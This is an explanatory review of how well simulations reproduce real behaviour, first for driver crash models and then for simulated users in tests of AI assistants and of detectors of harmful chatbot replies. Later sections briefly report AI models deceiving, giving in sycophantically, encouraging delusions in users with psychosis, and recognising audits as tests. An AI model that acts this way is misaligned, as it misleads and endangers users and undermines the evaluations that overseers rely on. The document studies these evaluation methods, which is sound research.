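The researchers set a threshold of 0.2 per second for the inverse of the time-to-collision, which corresponds to a time-to-collision of 5 s. A driver who is watching the road responds at about that point. A driver who is looking away at that point starts braking half a second after looking back. Glances away from the road that end before the threshold is reached have no effect.

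Suppose a driver is closing at 10 m/s on a car travelling at a steady speed, and reaches the threshold at a distance of 50 m. If the driver looks away for another 3 s, the gap is 15 m when braking starts. Braking at 5 m/s² uses 10 m of that gap before the speeds match, so there is no crash. If the driver looks away for 4 s instead, only 5 m remain when braking starts, and the car hits the one ahead with a speed difference of about 7 m/s (25 km/h).

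The researchers applied the model to 103 real rear-end crashes from GIDAS. For each crash, they kept the reconstructed movements of the leading car, removed the following driver's braking, and used the model to set when and how hard that driver braked. With 67 glance lengths and six braking strengths, each real crash had 402 possible versions, or 41,406 in total. The researchers weighted the versions by how common each glance length and braking strength is, and adjusted the weights so that a real crash with many simulated versions would not dominate the result. They then added the sleeping drivers.

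Unlike the Michigan group, Bärgman and colleagues did not tune their model to match crash data, but they did change one input during the work. At first they used glances from 20 Volvo employees, who knew they were taking part in a study on a Swedish highway. These glances were similar overall to those in SHRP2, and drivers in both datasets watched the road about 80% of the time. But the longest glance lasted 2.6 s in the Swedish data and 6.7 s in SHRP2. Once they realised how much the longest glances mattered, they switched to SHRP2, which improved the match with real crashes. There are good independent reasons for the switch, since SHRP2 is larger and its drivers were driving as part of their everyday lives. Still, the match would be stronger evidence if they had chosen the data in advance.

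The choice of glance data affected crash severity, measured by delta-v (the change in a car's speed during the impact), more than either of the model settings that were varied. Using the Swedish glances lowered the average delta-v by 1.4 km/h, while raising the drivers' reaction time from 0.5 s to 0.8 s changed it by only about 0.4 km/h. In the 2017 study of warnings and brakes, Bärgman and colleagues found that the choice of glance data made little difference to their estimates of how many crashes a safety system prevents. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because the 2017 study didn't estimate how severe the crashes were.

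### The crashes a database leaves out

The simulated crashes had an average delta-v of 13.6 km/h, compared with 17.8 km/h for the real ones. This comparison unfairly makes the simulated crashes look too mild because the real ones are subject to selection bias, which means that the way cases enter a data set makes them unrepresentative. The model produces crashes of every severity, whereas GIDAS includes only those that injure somebody, and about 70% of rear-end crashes damage only property.

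Selection bias can distort a detector's score as well. Suppose a brake prevents 95% of minor crashes and 80% of crashes that would injure someone, and that 70% of crashes are minor. Its recall is 90.5% on all crashes but 80% on an injury-only database. An accurate simulator that produced the full range would appear to overstate the brake's recall by more than ten points. (The recall figures are invented, but the difference is larger than the one Olleja and colleagues found between near-crashes and real crashes.)

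In their 2024 study, Bärgman and colleagues corrected for this by estimating which simulated crashes would have been severe enough to enter GIDAS. No source records every minor crash, so they had to reconstruct the missing part:

1. They obtained data on 912 people in crashes from Folksam, a Swedish insurer. Of these, 43% were uninjured. The data left out crashes with low repair costs.
2. They added crashes at the lowest speeds until 70% of the people were uninjured, and fitted a smooth curve to the severity of these minor crashes.
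3. They added minor crashes following that curve to the GIDAS data, to estimate what a complete database would contain.
4. They looked for a formula that would turn this complete database back into the original one. It gives the chance that a crash of a given severity would be included:

$$P(\text{included}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,4.15-0.388\,\Delta V}}$$

Here $\Delta V$ is the delta-v in km/h. The chance is about 10% at 5 km/h, 50% at 10.7 km/h and 97% at 20 km/h. The researchers then applied the same formula to the simulated crashes. For comparison, they tested a simpler model in which the driver brakes a certain reaction time after the brake lights ahead come on.

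| | Average delta-v |
|---|---|
| Real crashes in GIDAS | 17.8 km/h |
| Four-cause model, uncorrected | 13.6 km/h |
| Four-cause model, corrected | 17.5 km/h |
| Brake-light model, corrected | 22.6 km/h |

After the correction, the four-cause model comes within 0.3 km/h of the real average. Although the correction came partly from GIDAS, it does not make every set of simulated crashes match the real ones. The brake-light model's crashes were still much too severe after the same correction, and implied more than twice the real risk of serious injury. That model also could not handle 35 of the 103 crashes, because it reacts only to brake lights and the leader in those crashes was already stationary or never braked.

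The close match is partly luck, though. When the researchers varied the assumed share of minor crashes from 55% to 85%, the corrected average changed by about 2.6 km/h, far more than the remaining gap. The model also had an easier task than a traffic simulator, which must create the dangerous situation as well as the driver's response. Each simulated crash began with the reconstructed speeds and positions of a real one, so the model had to generate only the following driver's behaviour in the last few seconds.

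A stricter check compared each real crash with its own simulated versions. If the model were exactly right, a real crash would be equally likely to fall anywhere in the range of severities simulated from it. Too many real crashes fell towards the severe end. Some unevenness is expected with only 103 crashes, and the absence of minor crashes from GIDAS may also explain part of it. But the check revealed a bias that was hard to see in the overall distribution, where errors in different crashes can cancel out. The researchers did not report significance tests, because with thousands of simulated crashes even a trivial difference would be significant. Equivalence tests avoid this problem by testing whether a difference is small enough to ignore.

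Another approach is to combine sources with different biases. In *Model-Based Generation of Representative Rear-End Crash Scenarios Across the Full Severity Range*, Wu, Flannagan and colleagues (2024) point out that crash databases contain too many severe crashes, while traffic simulations based on everyday driving tend to produce too few. They combined GIDAS with SHRP2, which includes minor crashes, and with an American database of crashes in which at least one vehicle had to be towed. They weighted the combined data to represent American rear-end crashes of every severity and used the result to generate 5,000 synthetic crashes.

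Wu and colleagues weighted their synthetic crashes to match combined data from different sources, which should give a detector a more realistic mix of mild and severe crashes than any one source would. However, they checked the synthetic crashes against the same combined data, so the check can't reveal a bias in those data. Olleja's thesis cites a review that found almost no studies checking whether the crashes generated by driver models have realistic impact speeds or injury risks.

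### Perfect distraction monitors

Bärgman and colleagues used their crash model to assess driver monitoring systems, which alert drivers who look away from the road for too long. They tested two imaginary monitors, one that prevents all glances longer than 3 s and one that prevents all those longer than 2 s. To simulate them, they deleted the longer glances from the SHRP2 data, scaled up the remaining ones to keep the share of time spent looking at the road the same, and reran the crash simulations.

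The 3 s monitor avoided 37% of the crashes and the 2 s monitor avoided 51%. The remaining crashes were also milder, with an average delta-v of 10.5 km/h for the 3 s monitor and 10.1 km/h for the 2 s monitor, instead of 13.6 km/h. With the 2 s limit, 30 of the 103 original crashes no longer produced any simulated crash.

These percentages apply only to drivers who are awake. If the monitor does nothing for sleeping drivers, its recall on their crashes is zero, and its overall recall depends on how common those crashes are. The 2 s monitor would avoid 48% of all the crashes if sleeping drivers account for 6.6% of them, the lowest published estimate, and 41% if they account for 20%, the highest. We can't tell from the recordings behind the glance data which estimate is right.

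The model may also overstate how many long glances the monitors could prevent, because it draws glances from everyday driving without regard to how close the car ahead is. Real drivers adapt somewhat. In Olleja's thesis, an analysis of more than 6,000 hours of driving found that drivers who follow closely take slightly shorter glances. At a time gap of 0.7 s, this reduced their estimated crash risk by about 25%, although the risk remained much higher than at longer gaps. A second analysis found that when drivers are closing quickly on the car ahead, they start far fewer glances away from the road, and long ones become rarer.

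Even if the model were perfect, the 51% would only estimate what the intervention could achieve if it always worked. By deleting every long glance, the researchers assumed that the monitor always detects distraction and that drivers always obey its alerts. A real monitor has to recognise from a camera image that the driver has looked away for too long, and the test doesn't measure how well it does this. A monitor that fails whenever the driver wears sunglasses, or one that raises a false alarm every minute, would get the same score as a monitor with neither fault.

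Suppose a monitor detects 80% of long glances and drivers look back at the road in time after 70% of its alerts. If the missed glances and late responses are unrelated to how dangerous the situation is, the monitor would avoid roughly 29% of the crashes (0.8 × 0.7 × 51%). Bärgman and colleagues present their monitors as a demonstration of the method and acknowledge that no real system would perform as well. They cite an estimate that assuming perfect sensors can overstate the benefit of an emergency brake by 50%.

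Engineers could replace the ideal monitor with glance data from drivers who have a real one, as the researchers suggest. That would show how the whole system changes drivers' behaviour, taking into account the glances the monitor misses and the alerts drivers ignore. To measure detection separately, they would need camera recordings of real drivers with every long glance labelled by hand, including many hours of attentive driving to count false alarms. The crash model can't generate those recordings because it simulates only a driver's glance length and braking strength, not the driver's face.

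## How closely do simulated users behave like real users of AI systems?

The crash models only had to generate glances and braking. Simulating a user is harder in one respect, because the AI system answers the user's messages and the detector reads them, so the wording has to be realistic too. Most simulated users write more politely than people do and give more information at once, which tends to make the AI system look better than it is in customer-service tests. The best recent simulators come much closer to people's style, but their reactions to an assistant that is unhelpful or disagrees with them vary a lot from model to model, and the comparisons with real people are too small to measure rare behaviour.

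### How developers make a simulated user

The most common kind of simulated user is an ordinary language model with written instructions. The instructions give it a goal, such as returning a pair of headphones, and often a persona, such as a 30-year-old man or an angry customer. The model reads the conversation so far and writes the user's next message. Nobody has fitted it to records of how real users behave. Its behaviour comes from its general training, which mostly prepared it to be a helpful assistant, and from what whoever wrote the instructions thinks users are like.

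Some developers instead train a model on messages that real users wrote. They swap the roles in recorded chats so the model learns to predict the user's next message instead of the assistant's. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a project that reused 384,000 human conversations in this way. Training on real messages is the nearest equivalent to calibrating a driver model, and it has the same weakness, because rare messages have very little influence on the result.

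Researchers can also keep a general model and give it a profile of a real person. In *RealUserSim*, Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026) started with 3.2 million conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chats with AI models. They kept 21,637 longer ones in English and had GPT-4o write profiles of 7,275 users. Each profile contains up to 15 instructions, such as using "hmm" to show hesitation, with examples from the person's messages.

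Developers use a profile to calibrate the simulator to one person's style, and their choice of profiles determines how often each type of person appears in a test. *Know You First and Be You Better* (2025) describes a sampler that keeps common types of user common while covering rarer ones. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) describes a method that generates new users from a distribution learned from real ones, instead of reusing particular people's profiles.

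### Real people in a customer-service test

The most direct comparisons between simulated and real users use τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark from 2024. A language model plays a customer of an airline or an online shop, and an AI agent helps the customer using tools that can look up and change records. The agent has to follow company policy. At the end, a program checks whether the records are in the expected state, for instance whether the right order has been cancelled.

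Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 people to play the customer instead. Three people attempted each of 165 tasks, and 31 simulators attempted the same tasks with the same agent. The table compares the people's messages with those of one simulator, GPT-4o.

| Share of messages that | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| are short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
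| are polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| switch to another strategy | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulators also tended to give details upfront that people leave out until asked. In a software development example from *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026), a real person asked for a house-hunting app for Kenya and only in later messages named it, asked for a backend and said where to host it. A simulated user attempting the same task included all of this in its reply to the agent's first question, so an agent tested on that simulated user doesn't have to handle requirements that arrive late.

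These differences affected the agent's task completion rate, which was 63.6% with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. A developer using the simulator with the highest rate would expect about 22 failures in 100 conversations, when there would be about 36 with people. Most of the general-purpose simulators overestimated the completion rate. Four models trained specifically to imitate users or people underestimated it, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to trouble following the task instructions.

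They combined measures of behaviour, task success and users' ratings into an index from 0 to 100. The best simulator scored 76.0, while people compared with other people scored 92.7. For each type of behaviour, the index compares the simulator's rate $M$ with the human rate $H$:

$$\text{score} = \frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}\times 100$$

Short messages made up 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages and 29.0% of people's, which gives GPT-4o a score of about 7. The formula only compares averages. If half of all customers were always polite and the other half never were, a simulator whose customers were all polite half the time would score 100. Zhou and colleagues describe the simulators as too uniform. The near absence of short messages fits that description, but this part of the index doesn't measure variety.

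The people in the study were paid to act out written tasks, so they weren't real customers either. A real customer who had lost a fare might be less patient. If so, the gap between simulated and real users could be larger than the study measured.

### When errors cancel out

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran a similar study with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They ran each of τ-bench's shopping tasks five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. They then chose 18 tasks, three for each possible number of successes from zero to five, and gave each participant four of them.

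By design, the simulated success rate on these tasks averages 50%. With American participants it was 45.2%, which seems reasonably close. But the simulator was wrong in different directions on different tasks. People succeeded 30.8% of the time on the tasks where the simulated customer always failed, and only 39.0% of the time where it succeeded in three runs out of five. Seshadri and colleagues measured this with a calibration error, which averages the gaps at each level of difficulty without letting them cancel out:

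$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_i w_i\left|s_i^{\text{people}}-s_i^{\text{simulated}}\right|$$

Here $s_i$ is the success rate at difficulty level $i$ and $w_i$ is that level's share of the human conversations. The result was 15.1 points, about three times the difference between the two averages.

Some of the gap on the hardest tasks comes from how the researchers chose them. A simulated customer that succeeds at a task one time in five on average will still fail five times in a row about a third of the time, so some of the "0%" tasks were probably easier than they looked. This can't explain the gap on the moderately difficult tasks, but there were only three tasks per level, so one unusual task could have a large effect.

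The errors also depended on who the people were.

| Participants | Success with people | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 points |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 points |
| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 points |

The difference between the two American dialect groups remained after the researchers accounted for age, education and experience with AI. It was widest among people aged 55 and over, at 52.1% against 33.4%, though the 33.4% figure comes from only 22 participants. Differences in success between countries were not statistically significant.

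Zhou and colleagues measured a version of the same calibration error on all 165 tasks, with a newer agent, and got a more favourable result. GPT-4o's error was 9.6 points, only slightly more than the 8.1 points between different groups of people. A simulator can therefore write quite differently from a person and still give roughly the right success rate at each level of difficulty.

An agent's measured success rate also depends on which model simulates the user. When Seshadri and colleagues changed only the model playing the customer, the agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. Zhu and colleagues tested another agent with six simulators and found a wider range on the shopping tasks, from 49.1% with GPT-5-mini as the customer to 75.4% with GPT-5. When they gave the simulators profiles of real users, success fell by 3.5 points on average, but the change for individual simulators ranged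 from a rise of 5.7 points to a fall of 15.5. With only six simulators and results varying that much, the average fall could be due to chance.

### Agreement on which assistant is better

The evidence is more favourable when the aim is to rank assistants. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) collected 909 conversations in which 107 people worked with nine AI models on maths problems or documents and then rated the assistant from 1 to 10. The researchers repeated the tasks with simulated users and had a language model rate the assistant. They then grouped the conversations by assistant and by the difficulty of the maths problem or the type of document, which gave 27 groups for each kind of task, and checked whether the two sets of ratings put the groups in the same order.

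| Rank correlation with human ratings | Without a profile | With a profile |
|---|---|---|
| Maths tutoring | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| Document creation | 0.55 | 0.70 |

These correlations are high enough to be useful, and the simulation cost less than 3% as much as the human study. But the document result is less impressive than it looks, because people gave most of the assistants similar ratings and only the two small Phi-3 models stood apart. If those two came last, a simulator that identified them and ranked the rest at random would reach a correlation of about 0.52. The simulator without a profile scored barely higher than that, but the one with a profile did better, so it must have detected some differences among the other assistants.

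The profiles also gave the simulators an advantage that they wouldn't have in a new test. Dou and colleagues extracted each profile, including the mathematical concepts the person was struggling with, from the conversation that the simulator was about to re-enact. *TRACER* (2026), which simulates customers of a business, limits this kind of leak by hiding the outcome of the conversation while building the profile, so the profile can't reveal whether the customer eventually gave their contact details.

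Averaging over groups also hides how much people differ. When two people worked on the same maths problem with the same assistant, only one reached the right answer in 35.3% of cases. A simulator can rank the assistants correctly without reproducing any of this variation.

### Copying how people write

Zhu and colleagues tested whether their profiles made simulated users resemble particular people. For each of 600 WildChat conversations, they had a simulator pursue the real user's goal, with and without that user's profile. Unlike Dou and colleagues, they removed any examples that came from the test conversation. GPT-4o then judged whether the real and simulated users matched in five respects.

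| Share of conversations judged to match | Without a profile | With a profile |
|---|---|---|
| Personality and mood | 7.2% | 39.0% |
| Writing style | 6.2% | 26.2% |
| Technical knowledge | 93.3% | 93.2% |
| Way of sharing information | 7.7% | 36.0% |
| Pacing | 6.5% | 32.0% |
| Average | 24.2% | 45.3% |

Technical knowledge inflates the averages because it matched almost every time, even without the profiles. When technical knowledge is excluded, the profiles raised the match rate from 7% to 33%, which still leaves two thirds of the comparisons without a match.

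Hand-written personas can make simulated users less realistic. When told to play an angry customer, some models exaggerated until they no longer resembled any real person, even adding stage directions such as sniffling. The same instruction produced very different behaviour in different models. Zhou and colleagues wrote a persona based on their own findings about how people behave. It brought some of the simulator's habits closer to human ones, but the simulator's overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

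Training seems to work better than instructions for making simulated users behave like real ones. *AutoSim* (2026) reports that a model asked to play someone using a search tool wrote 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real users. Telling the model to be terse or showing it real messages changed the length, but the simulated sessions were still almost as easy to recognise. Changing the model's weights closed the gap. *MIMESIS* (2026), a small model trained to simulate users, scores 94.0 on Zhu and colleagues' matching test, compared with 80.6 for Claude Opus 5, the best of the other models tested.

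Those October 2026 scores are far above the 45.3 that GPT-4o scored with profiles, so stiff, over-polite writing may soon stop being the main problem. But a language model judges the test, and the conversations cover everyday subjects such as business, travel and shopping.

### When the assistant is bad

An assistant that keeps misunderstanding puts a user under mild strain, which is closer to the conditions for a serious failure than a smooth conversation is. For *ConvApparel*, Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026) paid 897 people to shop for clothes with an AI assistant and collected 4,146 conversations. They randomly assigned one in five conversations to a deliberately bad assistant that misread keywords, dwelt on irrelevant trivia and searched the catalogue poorly. Afterwards, participants reviewed each conversation and rated how they had felt at every step. Frustration averaged 0.16 with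 the bad assistant and 0.06 with the good one.

The researchers then compared three simulators based on Google's Gemini models. The first had only written instructions, including one to leave if it felt overly annoyed. The second also received the three most similar human conversations before each message. The third was trained on the human conversations. For the main test, the researchers gave the second and third simulators data only from conversations with the good assistant, then had them talk to the bad one. They call this counterfactual validation because it tests how a simulator behaves under conditions absent from its data.

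When the assistant was bad, both simulators that had learned from people became more frustrated, asked for more clarification and accepted fewer recommendations, much as real shoppers did. The simulator that had only instructions stayed unnaturally polite and patient, according to Google's own summary of the work (Meshi and Goldman, 2026). This is encouraging because nobody had shown the two better simulators how people react to a bad assistant. The driving studies had few such matches with behavior that the simulator had not been tuned to reproduce.

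However, a language model judged how frustrated the simulated shoppers were, and its judgements correlated only weakly (about 0.17) with what real shoppers reported feeling. Human observers' judgements were no more accurate. The result therefore shows only that the simulated shoppers looked about as frustrated to an outsider as real ones did. Meshi and colleagues also tested only one kind of bad assistant. The participants were paid and knew they were trying a prototype, which may have made them more patient than ordinary customers.

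All three simulators badly failed a different test, in which a classifier was trained to tell human conversations from simulated ones. It was right 99% of the time, and a much simpler classifier that only counted words and pairs of words was right 92% of the time. The simulators can still be useful, since word choice may not matter when testing whether an assistant finds the right coat. It would matter if the system under test were a classifier that reads the user's words.

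### When the assistant disagrees

*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) compared simulated and real user messages in WildChat conversations, right after the assistant had clearly challenged or endorsed something the user believed. The simulator received the conversation up to that point and wrote the next user message. Another language model decided whether each message pushed back, meaning that the user disputed the assistant's reply or insisted on their own position.

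| Share of replies that push back | After a challenge | After an endorsement | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% | 12.3 points |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% | 8.2 points |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% | 19.8 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% | 17.0 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% | 6.4 points |

The first two rows come from 1,777 conversations and the Claude rows from about 200. Luna's overall rate of pushback is plausible, but it doesn't depend on whether the assistant agrees. Sonnet and Opus react to disagreement, but they push back more than twice as often as people. A simulator can therefore come close to people on one of these measures and still be wrong on the other.

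Luna seems to respond to whether the assistant is correct. When the assistant endorsed a belief that was judged wrong, Luna objected 58% of the time, compared with 12% for real users. In one such conversation, a user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the assistant partly agreed. The real user then restated the argument, while Luna, playing the same user, explained why it was mistaken.

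This could distort tests of sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to give in to users who disagree with them. The tester wants to know whether the model will keep a correct answer under pressure, but a simulated user like Luna applies pressure mainly when the answer is wrong and the model should change it.

The size of Luna's error is uncertain. When challenged, Luna often replied that the assistant had misread the request, and Huang estimates that about half of these replies were really a way of insisting. Counting a third to a half of them as pushback reduces the gap between Luna and real users from 12 points to between 5 and 8, and counting all of them removes it. The size is also uncertain because language models made all the judgements about which replies were pushback and which beliefs were correct.

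Showing Luna real replies to similar challenges and endorsements brought its overall rate of pushback closer to the human rate, but it still pushed back equally often after both. Telling it to use only knowledge the user had shown restored a realistic difference between the two. Even then, it disputed 52% of the challenges it was likely to consider mistaken, about the same share as before.

### A different assistant can produce a different user

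Developers often use simulated users to compare two versions of an AI system. They give both versions the same personas and assume that any difference in the results comes from the systems. *The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) shows that this assumption can fail because the simulated user's unstated characteristics depend on the system's responses.

Their example is a 30-year-old man talking to one of two health coaches. One coach discusses exercise in technical terms and the other in general terms. The persona doesn't specify how fit the man is, so the language model fills in whatever suits the conversation. A real man's fitness wouldn't depend on which coach he met, but the model may write like a serious athlete with the technical coach and like someone who rarely exercises with the other.

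Let $x$ stand for the unstated characteristics, $a$ for the coach and $Y$ for the user's rating. The average simulated rating is

$$E[Y\mid a] = \sum_x E[Y\mid a,x]\;P(x\mid a)$$

In a real experiment that assigns people to coaches at random, the last factor is the same for both coaches, but in the simulation it can differ between them. Suppose, in an invented example, that athletes rate either coach 6 out of 10 and everyone else rates either coach 8, so the coaches are equally good.

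| | Technical coach | General coach |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated users who become athletes | 80% | 20% |
| Average simulated rating | 6.4 | 7.6 |
| Average rating if half of users are athletes | 7.0 | 7.0 |

The general coach appears to be 1.2 points better only because it talked to users who were easier to please. The crash studies avoided this problem by drawing a driver's glances from a fixed list, so adding an emergency brake couldn't change where the driver looked.

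To detect the problem, Lin and colleagues asked simulated users about things that the system under test could not have changed. In one experiment, an assistant praised or criticised a book or film, and they then asked the simulated user about their race, citizenship and politics. An assistant's opinion of a film can't change anyone's race, so any difference between the two conditions means the simulated population has shifted. They found such shifts in several model families. In the film test, the two smallest and oldest models shifted very little, perhaps because they are worse at inferring what kind of person would have that conversation.

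The remedy is to specify the missing characteristics in advance. The researchers repeatedly asked the simulated users about themselves, added the answers to the persona in both conditions and reran the experiment. Adding general facts such as income and education sometimes increased the shift at first. Adding answers to questions closely related to the experiment's subject usually reduced it, although one model, GPT-OSS-20B, hardly improved. The estimated effect of the assistant's attitude also changed over the early rounds and then stabilized, which suggests that the original estimates were biased. Without running the same experiment on people, we can't tell how close the final estimates are to the truth.

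### Averages, spread and the tail

*User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023) describes the old practice of comparing simulated users of search engines and chatbots with real ones on overall statistics, such as conversation length. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) measured the whole distribution of behaviour instead. They took 5,000 real WildChat conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing, and had 24 simulators pursue the same goals. A language model described how each user behaved, such as how they made requests and responded to answers. Software then sorted the descriptions into 500 clusters of similar behaviour.

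If $P(c)$ is the share of real conversations in cluster $c$ and $Q(c)$ is the share of simulated ones, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them is

$$JS = \frac12\sum_c P(c)\log\frac{P(c)}{M(c)}+\frac12\sum_c Q(c)\log\frac{Q(c)}{M(c)},\qquad M=\frac{P+Q}{2}$$

It is zero when the two distributions are identical.

| Compared with real users | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users with similar goals | 0.028 | 0.020 |
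| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| Random mix of the two | 0.226 | 0.459 |

On coding tasks, Gemini had the smallest gap from real users of any single simulator, but that gap was still about nine times the gap between two groups of real users. It rarely reproduced the terse, commanding users in the real data, and it invented enthusiastic ones who offered greetings and thanks. Mixing simulators that behave differently helped a little.

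This is the best available evidence on spread, but it can't measure the tail. If one real user in 10,000 behaves in a certain way and the simulator never does, the omission adds less than 0.0001 to the divergence, which is negligible compared with 0.246. The behaviour would probably not appear in a sample of 5,000 conversations anyway.

The same limit applies to the other comparisons. A behaviour must have an underlying rate of at least about $3/n$ to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once in $n$ conversations.

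| Study | What it compares | Human conversations | Rarest behaviour likely to appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | average behaviour and success | 495 | 1 in 165 |
| Zhu and colleagues | resemblance to individual users | 600 | 1 in 200 |
| Dou and colleagues | average ratings of assistants | 909 | 1 in 300 |
| Seshadri and colleagues | success by difficulty and group | about 1,370 | 1 in 460 |
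| Huang | change in the rate of pushback | 1,777 | 1 in 590 |
| Meshi and colleagues | spread, and reaction to a bad assistant | 4,146 | 1 in 1,400 |
| Mehri and colleagues | spread of behaviour | 5,000 per task | 1 in 1,700 |

One real example is also far too few for a comparison, which would need dozens. The studies by Huang and by Meshi and colleagues come closest to the tail because they examine how users react when something goes wrong. But frustration with a shopping assistant and arguments with a chatbot are too common to belong to the tail.

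Real examples of rare behaviour are less scarce for AI users than they were for drivers. Zhu and colleagues began with 3.2 million WildChat conversations, in which a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 conversations should appear about 320 times. Researchers could search for those conversations and compare them with simulated ones, but none of the seven studies did.

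## Can simulated users fairly test detectors of rare AI failures?

Simulated users can show that a chatbot can give a harmful reply or that a detector can miss one, but not yet how often either happens with real people. Clinicians have checked whether simulated patients seem realistic and whether automated judges score replies as an expert would. But no published study has compared the same detector's recall on simulated and real people at risk. One of the few measurements on real conversations is based on only six cases.

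### How such a test runs

Most of these tests use three language models. One is instructed to play a user, such as a person in crisis, someone with growing delusions, a teenager or an ordinary customer. The second is the system under test, which replies. The third, the judge, reads the conversation and scores the replies against a written guide to flag harmful ones. Some companies also run a classifier alongside their chatbot to flag users at risk. The judge and the classifier are both detectors, and either can miss cases it should flag.

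Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, automates the process. A researcher writes a short instruction describing what to test, an "auditor" model simulates the situation and plays the user, and a judge model picks out the most worrying conversations for a person to read. Anthropic first ran it on 14 models with 111 instructions, covering behaviours such as deception and encouraging a user's delusion. According to Anthropic, Petri has been part of the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) adds 70 scenarios and makes the test harder for a model to recognise.

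Petri mainly searches for failures, so its scenarios don't need to be as rare in the test as they are in real life. Two mental-health tests come closer to measurement, and clinicians have checked both.

*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) examined a test called VERA-MH. Clinicians wrote ten user profiles, which differed in how suicidal the person was and how openly they talked about it. Three language models played these users in 90 conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Six clinicians from Spring Health, which developed the test, then rated the conversations, with three clinicians reading each one.

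*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes SIM-VAIL, a test built on Petri. It combines five conditions, such as psychosis, mania and depression, with six things a user might want, such as agreement with a false belief or help with a risky plan. Each of the 30 simulated users talked to each of nine chatbots three times, for a total of 810 conversations of up to ten turns. The chatbots behaved worst with users who had psychosis or mania, and got worse as conversations went on, which a test with only one question per conversation would miss.

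### What clinicians have checked

The VERA-MH results are good for the judge and mixed for the simulated users. Agreement here is a statistic that equals 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than expected by chance.

| What Bentley and colleagues measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Agreement between clinicians about the chatbot's behaviour | 0.77 |
| Agreement between the judge (GPT-4o) and the clinicians' majority view | 0.81 |
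| Share of potentially harmful behaviour that the judge also flagged, across four judges | 77% to 85% |
| Realism of the user's mental-health problems, out of 5 | 3.4 |
| Realism of the user's way of communicating, out of 5 | 2.9 |
| Ratings in which the user's suicide risk matched the instructions | 72% |
| Ratings in which the user's openness matched the instructions | 37% |

The judge agreed with the clinicians about as well as they agreed with each other, so it is a reasonable substitute for them on conversations like these. But it missed between 15% and 23% of what the clinicians considered potentially harmful, depending on which model acted as judge.

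The last two rows show that in more than a quarter of ratings, clinicians saw a different level of suicide risk from the one in the simulated user's instructions. Nearly all of these differences were of one level, and in 53 of 59 cases the clinician thought the user was at lower risk. These disagreements weaken one attraction of simulation, which is that the tester knows from the instructions whether the detector should raise an alarm. If a developer scored a detector against the instructions, one that judged exactly as the clinicians did would lose marks.

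Openness matters because people often hide suicidal thoughts, which makes them harder to detect. Bentley and colleagues found that the judge agreed with clinicians more closely when the simulated user was open and at imminent risk, although the subgroups were small. A test with too many open users would therefore overstate recall, just as a test without catch-up crashes overstated how well the emergency brakes worked. The ten profiles included nobody under 18, so VERA-MH can't show how a chatbot treats suicidal minors. Clinicians found the simulated users repetitive, so the developers have since given them a memory of what they have already said.

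In SIM-VAIL, 27 clinicians gave 488 ratings of individual exchanges. The simulated users scored 4.15 out of 5 for realism, and the clinicians chose "reads as genuine" 44% of the time and "clearly artificial" only 1%. The automated judge's scores for worrying behaviour correlated with a clinician's at 0.49, compared with 0.41 between two clinicians rating the same exchange. If the clinicians' errors are independent, even a perfect judge would correlate with a single clinician at only about $\sqrt{0.41} \approx 0.64$, so the automated judge reached about three quarters of the maximum.

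Making a simulated user's messages more realistic may not make the whole conversation realistic. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* describes giving Petri's auditor a tool for writing more lifelike messages. The individual messages became harder to tell from real ones, but the audits as a whole did not become more realistic. Their storylines and harmful scenarios still made them recognizable as audits.

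SIM-VAIL's storylines are also adversarial. The simulated user is instructed to provoke a failure while staying in character, and the conversation ends early if the auditor model classifies the attempt as successful. Some real users with psychosis may press a chatbot to agree with them, but they are not planning each message to make it fail. The scores therefore show how well a chatbot resists deliberate attempts to make it fail, rather than how often it fails people with psychosis.

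Clinicians can judge whether a message is plausible, but not how often people send messages like it. The same limit applies to the ratings in *SimAI* (2026), in which 30 mental-health professionals and trainees interviewed simulated patients and rated them more authentic than patients simulated by other methods. Every patient in a set can be convincing even if the set leaves out a common way of asking for help.

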